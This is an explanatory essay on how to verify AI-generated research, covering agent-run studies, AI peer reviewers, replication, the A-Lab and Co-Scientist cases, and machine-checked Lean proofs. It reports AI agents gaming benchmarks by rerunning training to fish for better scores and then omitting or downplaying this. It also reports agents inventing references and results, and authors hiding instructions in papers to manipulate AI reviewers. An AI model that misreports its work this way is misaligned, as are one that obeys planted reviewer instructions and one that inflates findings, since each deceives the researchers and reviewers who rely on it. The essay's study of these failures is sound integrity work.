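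The organisers also searched the web for every reference in every paper, and only 111 papers (44%) had none that looked invented. Some flagged references may have been real but hard to find online. Still, human co-authors could correct these papers before submitting them, and they reported that many references their AI systems produced were invented or only loosely relevant. Some also complained that the systems overstated weak findings.

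Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of submissions but 15% of accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement improved the papers, although researchers estimated AI's share of the work themselves, and more capable researchers may have chosen to be more involved.

The three AI reviewers often disagreed. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only positive results. But the AI reviewers also found real errors, such as a statistic that had one value in the text and another in a table. Since people reviewed only the papers that the AI reviewers rated highly,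 the conference's results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

### Two agent-run studies and the experts who rejected them

Kirgis and colleagues argue that acceptance by a conference is weak evidence that an AI system does good research. Agents write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues instead propose a shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the research question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's attempt to answer it. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

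The team used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, the Personas paper, was about whether people can break down a language model's typical patterns of behaviour into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was about a detector that would raise an alarm when TabPFN, a type of network that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

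For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full internet access. It could request reviews from a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable.

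| Criterion | Personas study | TabPFN study |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both agents could do the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The experts found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests.

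The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the agent's experiments "bizarre" and thought its results came from choices made after the fact. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail.

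The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

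The team found no sign, however, that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick or manipulate their statistics. The agents dropped attractive claims when tests contradicted them and supplied code to reproduce every result. The team did find five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results, but the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

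The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Bias might explain a point or so in the scores, but some of the faults, such as inferring a general impossibility from six failures, are plain to anyone who reads the reviews. The team repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. A blind test that mixed agents' papers with human ones would be more convincing.

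Reviewing many papers this way would be hard. In a summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says it spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

### When an agent's report overstates its results

Agents were less honest in a study by the research group Epoch AI. The group tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

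Neither method came close to SDPO's improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and after Epoch allowed for this and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its report claimed that it had.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a better result. Their transcripts show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's report did not mention them.

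The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the problem was what the reports omitted, not that they were directly untrue. A conference reviewer with only the report would have read about a new method with a plausible mechanism and a better score. Epoch's researchers found the problems because they had the transcripts and checked each result.

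Epoch then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, even though it had searched for that name in the code Epoch supplied. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough for either model to match the original method.

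Agents were honest in the shadow evaluation but misleading in Epoch's study. Differences between models do not fully explain this, because Sol took part in both. When Kirgis and colleagues used Sol to repeat the TabPFN study, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. A more likely explanation is that the agents had different goals. Epoch's agents had to beat a score and could raise their own by repeating runs, while the agents in the shadow evaluation had to satisfy reviewers and could try to do so by making weaker claims. If this is right, reviewers should be most suspicious of an agent's paper when its main claim is that a score improved.

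### How well AI reviewers find flaws

Since people can't read everything that agents write, some researchers want AI to do the reviewing as well. Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that produces five separate reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. They compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions and found it performed about as well as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66% on papers too recent to have been in the model's training data. Human reviewers also scored 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

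They differ greatly in the kinds of mistakes they make, which that average does not show. The last column in the table below is calculated from the other two and shows how much a reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that the conference accepted the paper.

| Reviewer | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Effect of an acceptance on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
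| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 1.6 |

The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the recent papers that ICLR had rejected, so its approval is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Its rejections are more informative than those of human reviewers, because it rarely rejected a paper that ICLR had accepted. It is therefore more useful for screening out weak papers than for confirming good ones. The comparison with human reviewers is rough, since the human and AI figures come from different conferences.

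All these figures also measure agreement with other reviewers, not whether a paper's claims are true. Even acceptance by humans multiplies the odds of agreement by only 2.8, while an ordinary statistical test can multiply the odds that a claim is true by 16.

AI reviewers can catch errors that people miss. In the experiment where one human review in 79 found the inserted flaw, GPT-4 identified it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites findings that AI reviews overlap with human ones by 30% to 40%, and that 27% of ICLR reviewers revised their assessments when they received optional AI feedback.

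AI reviewers do much worse when a paper is designed to fool them. In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent wrote convincing papers with fabricated results, and AI reviewers accepted a high proportion of them. The reviewers often recommended acceptance even after noting problems with a paper's integrity. AI models asked to detect the fabricated papers did barely better than chance, and explicit instructions to check for integrity sometimes increased the acceptance rate.

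Authors can hide instructions in a paper, for instance telling any AI reviewer to give it a high score. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), such instructions appeared in papers at the 2025 meeting of ICML, a major AI conference. Agents4Science detected two attempts and accepted neither paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that current models are still vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

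An AI reviewer that reads only the paper has the same blind spots as a person who does. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation". This tool was also the most lenient of the review tools available to the agents in the shadow evaluation. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight in their final reports.

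The agents' stricter reviewer rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence that AI can recognise poor research even when it cannot do good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

AI reviewing is already common, with or without permission. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites evidence from ICLR 2024 that reviews written with AI help tended to give higher scores and made borderline papers more likely to be accepted. However, detectors often misclassify a review as AI-written when a person wrote it and used AI only to polish the language.

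### What journals and conferences require

Most publishers have focused on who can be an author and what authors must disclose. In 2023, *Nature* and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Both expect authors to disclose how they used such tools. The preprint site arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, adopted a similar policy that year, under which authors must report significant use of generative AI and are responsible for everything in the paper. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models and said it could reject papers that broke the rule.

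Rules for reviewers are less settled. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that journals and conferences prohibited AI reviewers as well as AI co-authors. ICML has since run a randomised experiment on the use of AI in its 2026 reviews. It also publishes the reviews of accepted papers. In a survey, many researchers thought doing so would discourage careless AI-generated submissions and reviews. Respondents were divided on whether conferences should provide official AI reviews.

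Rules against AI authorship make clear who is responsible if a paper turns out to be wrong, but they do less to help a reviewer find the error. A typical disclosure lists the tasks for which the authors used AI. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, disclose that they used it for formatting, copyediting, coding and help with analysing logs. The Agents4Science checklist is more detailed, with separate estimates of AI involvement in hypotheses, experiments, analysis and writing. But an author could fill it in truthfully without revealing that an agent had run an experiment 200 times and reported only the best result.

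Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code for any research an AI system conducts on its own. Mo also wants agents' work recorded automatically, and says that no major journal requires this. Having people read all the logs would be expensive, so Mo proposes checking everything automatically, having people inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and fully reviewing the most important claims. The AI auditor's 74% accuracy suggests that automated checks on logs would help but still miss many problems.

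### Should researchers have to publish the whole process?

Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* (2026) mainly addresses claims that language models can reason their way to new science, rather than the scientific results themselves. He argues that such claims fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be open to refutation, because outsiders lack the information needed to refute them.

It is hard to verify that a model's discovery is new, because the model may have found it in its training data, perhaps in another language or in different terms, and the public cannot search that data. Developers also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. Nobody can tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts without a transcript of the conversation. Judging how much the model helped is also impossible without a record of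 failed attempts or an estimate of what the same people could have done without AI.

Mossel proposes publishing the training algorithm, the training data with an effective tool for searching it, the resulting model, and the full transcript of its use. If a report claims that AI made the researchers more efficient, it should also say who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and what resources they used.

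One objection, based on the distinction between discovery and justification, is that these concerns matter little when people can check the result, as they can with the knot theorem or a formal proof. The objection seems right for such results, and Mossel could accept it, since his complaint is about claims that a machine found a theorem unaided or that nobody had found it before. A proof that the theorem is true cannot establish either claim.

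Anyone with enough computing power could check how well GPT-6 Astra's method performs, but the score would not reveal that the model had borrowed the main idea. Epoch's researchers worked that out from what the model did while writing the code, which supports Mossel's demand for transcripts.

But his claim that nobody can refute these reports is too strong. Someone can refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier paper with the same result, as happened with several of the Erdős problems that an AI appeared to have solved. A searchable copy of the training data would make this easier, but companies are unlikely to publish one. Without that data, researchers can still test whether a model can discover something new. Kirgis and colleagues used research that was not yet public, Epoch used a paper that its first two models had not seen, and Luo and colleagues invented a task.

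The objection is also weaker for experimental results than for proofs. If an agent reports that a new training method improves accuracy by two points, a reviewer cannot confirm the improvement by reading the paper, and the figure may be the best of many attempts. She needs either a record of every attempt or a new experiment.

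## Laboratory tests and independent replication

A laboratory can repeat a synthesis or an assay without knowing why an AI system proposed it, because it needs only the procedure and the materials. But scientists repeat studies in several ways, and each way catches some errors and misses others.

### Ways of repeating a study

In a reproduction, researchers rerun the original analysis on the original data. This exposes coding mistakes, undisclosed steps and misreported numbers, but any flaw in the data remains. In a reanalysis, they apply a different method to the same data, which exposes results that depend on one analyst's choices.

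A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible and collects new data. It can reveal that the first result was a fluke or the best of many attempts, but it may miss an error built into the procedure. For example, if a compound reacts with the dye that a laboratory uses to count living cells, it will seem to kill cells every time anyone repeats the assay. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different method, such as counting the cells under a microscope, and would expose the mistake.

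The line between direct and conceptual replication is blurred, because no replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, ask how someone today should repeat a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A researcher could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim.

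Without a rationale, it is hard to change the test method because researchers need some idea of what is essential to the claim. If a model predicts that a compound will kill cancer cells and gives no reason, a failure in a different cell type could mean that the prediction was false or that it never covered those cells.

### How often human research holds up

Any standard for AI-generated findings should take account of how often human findings hold up when checked. The best recent figures come from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results.

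| Check | What changes | Errors it can expose | Result in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing | Coding mistakes, missing steps, misreported numbers | 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, and 54% precisely |
| Reanalysis | The analysis | Results that depend on the analyst's choices | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size |
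| Direct replication | The data | Flukes and selective reporting | 49% of 164 papers replicated |
| Conceptual replication | The data and the method | Results that a quirk of the procedure produced | Not measured separately |

Reproduction depended heavily on whether data and code had been shared. When both were available, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the team assessed.

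The replications were large enough that they should nearly always have detected effects of the published size. But their median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A study needs about 120 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10. A replication sized for the published effect will therefore often miss a real but smaller one.

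The 49% replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new results, which makes the original result part of the evidence used to confirm it.

Published findings in laboratory biology often fail to replicate. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated published experiments that used one of three common methods. Of the 47 experiments with valid replications, 15% to 45% replicated, depending on the criterion.

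An AI system whose findings replicated half the time would therefore be doing about as well as these human authors, although journals may have improved since 2018 by requiring authors to share data and code. When scientists confirmed 86% of the data-analysis statements made by the AI system Kosmos, they were checking analyses of existing data, so the closest human figure is the 74% for reproduction, not the 49% for replication.

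### Repeating a result and repeating the process that found it

Any microbiologist with a sample of the antibiotic A1 can test it without access to the network that picked it. But other researchers need access to an AI system to check a claim that the system is good at finding antibiotics.

That is often impossible with commercial models because, as Mossel complained, developers keep updating them. For example, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues measured how well Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, performed on research goals that people had entered by February 2025. By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, Google had released a newer generation of the underlying model. The researchers expect newer models to improve the system, which is plausible, but the published measurements describe an older version.

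Even a model that stays the same may give different answers to the same question, because language models generate text partly at random. Researchers can deal with this as they do in drug trials, where patients also respond differently to the same drug, by running the model 100 times and reporting the rate of success. Another team can then see whether it gets a similar rate, provided that the model still exists. The research institute Data & Society therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues, in its *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025), that because of this variation traditional replication no longer establishes confidence.

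Publishing the model solves most of the problem of independent replication. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code, and many biologists complained that they could not test the paper's claims. The company released the code for academic use that November.

### Blind prediction of protein structures

Researchers can also test a system fairly without seeing inside it. Structural biologists have done this every two years since 1994 in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

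The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. They send each protein's amino acid sequence to the competing groups, who submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which group made which prediction. The usual score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids lie close to their true positions.

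In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 for predicting protein structures. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Nobody could explain how the network predicted each structure, yet most specialists quickly accepted that it worked.

The design of the CASP contest justified that confidence. The answers were not public, so the network could not have memorised them. The organisers chose the proteins, so the network's developers could not pick which ones to report. CASP therefore rules out leakage and selective reporting, two of the main ways an AI system's record can mislead. Luck was also implausible, because the contest included dozens of proteins.

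A good result in CASP supports only predictions of the kind that the contest tested. The 2020 scores measured how well models predicted the shapes of protein chains, so they were no reason to trust a model's placement of small molecules, where AlphaFold 3 later turned out to be less reliable. The contest also needs a steady supply of unpublished structures, since a structure is useless as a test once it is public. In most fields, nobody collects unpublished answers in this way.

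### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, is the best-known case of an AI system testing its own predictions. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The team chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured each product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the expected one and suggested another recipe if too little of the target had formed.

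The team originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. According to Chemistry World, Robert Palgrave of University College London pointed out "very serious problems" soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full reanalysis.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and for 35 of them found at least one serious error in the analysis.

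| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error involves disorder in crystals. Elements such as magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. It therefore listed many ordered versions of known disordered compounds as "theoretical". When the A-Lab tried to make these, it probably made the known disordered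 versions instead.

One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Its predicted diffraction pattern was almost identical to that of a disordered compound described in the 1980s, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays very similarly. Leeman and colleagues note that the compound is closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Szymanski and colleagues then went through the diffraction patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction*, dated 2026 in a catalogue record. They now say the software was right about 36 of its 40 reported successes and the other four are inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. They also say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

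The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards of success. (The number 36 appears in both by coincidence, and the two lists differ.) The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, so making a known disordered compound qualifies. Leeman and colleagues count that result as a failure because they asked whether the laboratory had discovered anything. The two groups still disagree about how well some of the patterns fit. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the A-Lab can often make a compound it targets, but not the claim that it discovered dozens of new ones.

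A direct replication would probably not have revealed the problem, because another laboratory with the same recipes, kind of X-ray machine and software would have obtained the same patterns and misread them in the same way. The A-Lab's software had checked whether the target material could explain the data. Leeman and colleagues found the problem from the published patterns alone, by checking whether known materials could explain the data just as well. They had to extract the measurements from published graphs, which they admit is not ideal, and they do not regard their own fits as final.

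X-rays alone may not settle the remaining cases. Neutron diffraction depends on atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so it can sometimes distinguish elements that look alike in X-ray diffraction.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, with each result feeding into the next experiment. At that speed, misinterpreting the first result could misdirect many later experiments before anyone notices.

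### Google's Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Co-Scientist is a system of several agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known result is about how genes for antibiotic resistance spread.

Some of these genes travel on stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which sit in the chromosomes of bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so biologists wondered why the same cf-PICIs turn up in very different species. A group led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had found by experiment that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different phages, but had not yet published the result.

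The group asked Co-Scientist the question, giving it what Gottweis and colleagues call "only minimal background information". Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range.

The biologists' decade of work on the problem included the experiments that showed the answer to be correct, so the common comparison with Co-Scientist's two days is misleading. Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis, and without those experiments nobody would have known it was true.

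Critics also questioned how new the idea was. In 2023 the same group had published a paper reporting that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread, and Co-Scientist had access to it. The biologists believed at the time that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumed limit that had held the biologists back. Penadés has said that the system put together pieces that had all been published already, in different places. The main text of the 2026 paper does not discuss the 2023 paper.

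The full answer was apparently not in print, so the system probably did not just look it up. But the remaining step was short, and the people who set the question already knew it had an interesting answer. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis, but poor evidence of how often it does so. To measure that, someone would have to run a version of CASP for hypotheses, collecting many unpublished findings and counting how often the system predicts them.

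Co-Scientist's agreement with the group also does little to confirm the biology, because Co-Scientist had read the group's earlier work, so its finding was not independent.

Laboratory tests of the system's other proposals gave mixed results. Gottweis and colleagues asked it for drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts chose three of its suggestions to test on cells. Two had limited effect. The third, KIRA6, was promising against one line of leukaemia cells, halving its survival at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a control line of non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower doses than it harmed those two leukaemia lines.

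A drug that works in cells may still fail in patients. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug that Co-Scientist suggested for leukaemia, was effective in some cell lines at a concentration of just 2 nanomolar. Yet an earlier phase 2 trial had found little benefit in leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but in a later analysis recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar to the one in the trial.

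### The experimenter's regress

A laboratory test is useful only if people can tell whether it worked. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a problem with this that he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists often judge an experiment by whether it gives the right result. When the right result is in dispute, they need to know the answer to tell whether the experiment was done properly, but they need a properly done experiment to find the answer.

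Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had detected them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detector was faulty or the others were, and nobody could decide which without first deciding whether the waves were real.

Data & Society considers an AI model that spots signs of disease in scans where doctors see none. Doctors can't check the model against their own reading of the scans, because the model is supposed to be better than they are. The institute concludes that only trusted social mechanisms, such as peer review and shared standards, can solve this problem.

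These mechanisms help, but other remedies are more direct. Doctors could follow the patients and see who falls ill. Physicists can feed a detector an artificial signal and check that it responds. Collins replied that this assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one. That is a fair point, but it narrows the dispute to a question physicists can investigate. Similarly, a materials laboratory can give its software diffraction patterns from known compounds, including disordered ones that resemble the target, and measure how often it misidentifies them.

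Another remedy is to judge the quality of an experiment before anyone sees its result. In the Brazilian project, laboratories received the original results only after finishing their own experiments. A committee then used summaries of how far each replication had departed from its protocol to decide which were valid, as *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* explains. The project lost almost a third of its replications this way, according to The Scientist, but nobody could dismiss a replication just because it had failed.

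In the 2020 CASP contest, the best prediction for one protein scored only 47 against a structure that researchers had worked out by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Either the prediction or the experimental structure could have been wrong. Researchers later used AlphaFold 2's model to guide a new analysis of the NMR measurements. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the new analysis cannot serve as an independent test of AlphaFold 2.

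The regress is hardest to escape when an AI system grades its own work. Co-Scientist rates hypotheses by having them compete in debates that its own agents judge, and Gottweis and colleagues found that the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a problem. Those ratings mean little unless they agree with an independent measure. On 11 research goals, experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given it 2.5. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) rightly insist in *Discovery Foundation Models* that a model's confidence or internal agreement is not sufficient evidence for a scientific claim.

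### What makes a replication independent

Two tests are independent if they are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason, but they can share a weakness in several ways.

| What the tests share | Error that could affect both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A quirk of the dataset, or answers that leaked into training | Auditors tested Kosmos's claim about the gene CDO1 on the dataset that Kosmos had analysed |
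| Model family | The same gaps in training and the same preferences | Gemini agents judge hypotheses that other Gemini agents proposed |
| Instrument | The same blind spot | X-ray diffraction often cannot tell ordered tin and antimony from disordered |
| Laboratory | The same contaminated stock, habits or unwritten tricks | One laboratory repeats its own assay |
| Analysis | The same questionable choice | Two teams fit their diffraction patterns with the same software settings |

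Even a modest overlap in the flaws of two tests makes passing the second much weaker evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, passing an ordinary test multiplied the odds that a candidate was good by 16. Suppose that a fifth of the worthless candidates that passed the first test did so because of a flaw the second test shares. All of those will pass again, along with 5% of the rest, so 24% of the remaining worthless candidates pass the second test instead of 5%. A second pass then multiplies the odds by only about 3.3.

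Researchers replicating a result can rarely change everything at once, and if they did, they would not know how to interpret a failure. It is usually best to change whatever is most likely to have caused a false result. For the A-Lab, this was the analysis, then the instrument. If an agent selected an effect from hundreds of runs, new data matter most, and the same laboratory could collect them. If one language model proposed a hypothesis and another endorsed it, researchers need an experiment, because a third language model would add little.

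Opacity makes this choice harder, because validators have to guess at a model's likely mistakes from its training data and its past errors.

### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could make some of these checks much cheaper. They are already good at reproducing published results from the original code and data. CORE-Bench, a test Princeton researchers released in 2024, gives an agent the code and data from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks when the test came out. In December 2025 the researchers corrected errors in the grading, which brought the score of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to 95%, and declared the test solved.

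Rebuilding a study from the paper alone is harder. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents try to recreate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent scored 21% at launch. On three of the papers, machine-learning researchers scored 41% after 48 hours. Agents have improved enormously since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current abilities. But current agents still sometimes fail. In Epoch AI's study, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the training method SDPO and failed.

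When an AI agent fails to replicate a paper's results, the paper may be wrong or the agent may be incompetent. This is a form of the experimenter's regress. Researchers can estimate how often the agent is at fault by testing it on a mix of papers whose results are known to hold up and papers with planted errors. If the agent fails to replicate a third of the sound papers, its failure to replicate a new paper is only weak evidence against that paper.

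AI agents can't yet predict replication results well enough to replace replication itself. In the SCORE programme, which began in 2019, groups of people forecast which findings would replicate and were right 76% to 78% of the time by their best measures. None of the three automated methods predicted replication consistently, though today's models might do better. But people were still wrong about more than one finding in five, even though they could read the authors' reasons for every claim.

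An agent can rerun an analysis in minutes, but only if the data are available, and they were unavailable for three quarters of the papers in SCORE. AI-run research should have less of this problem, because an agent can save its data and code automatically. But a badly designed experiment can still come with complete code, as the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues showed.

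## Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check whether each step of a complete mathematical proof follows from what came before. This leaves less room for error than repeating an experiment, since several laboratories can all make the same mistake. Mathematics is therefore the field where it matters least that nobody knows how an AI system reached its result.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formalising a proof used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

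### How Lean works

Lean, the programming language used for the Riemann proof, is the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, chose it mainly for Mathlib, its shared library of checked mathematics. Mathlib now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can build on.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, a number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. The statement is that if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The proof is that m = a + a and n = b + b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), which has the required form.

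A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against the definitions, the theorems already proved and the rules of logic. Even if the AI model that wrote the proof is unreliable, the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to read the proof. People still have to read the statement being proved and the definitions behind it, because the kernel cannot check whether they mean what the mathematician intended.

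### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would probably come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author fixes the first problem by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but writes that for any such numbers there is *some* n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is true and takes only a few lines to prove. If the two sides were equal for one exponent, c would be larger than both a and b, so raising the exponent by one would multiply the right side by more than the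 left. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think someone had found a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

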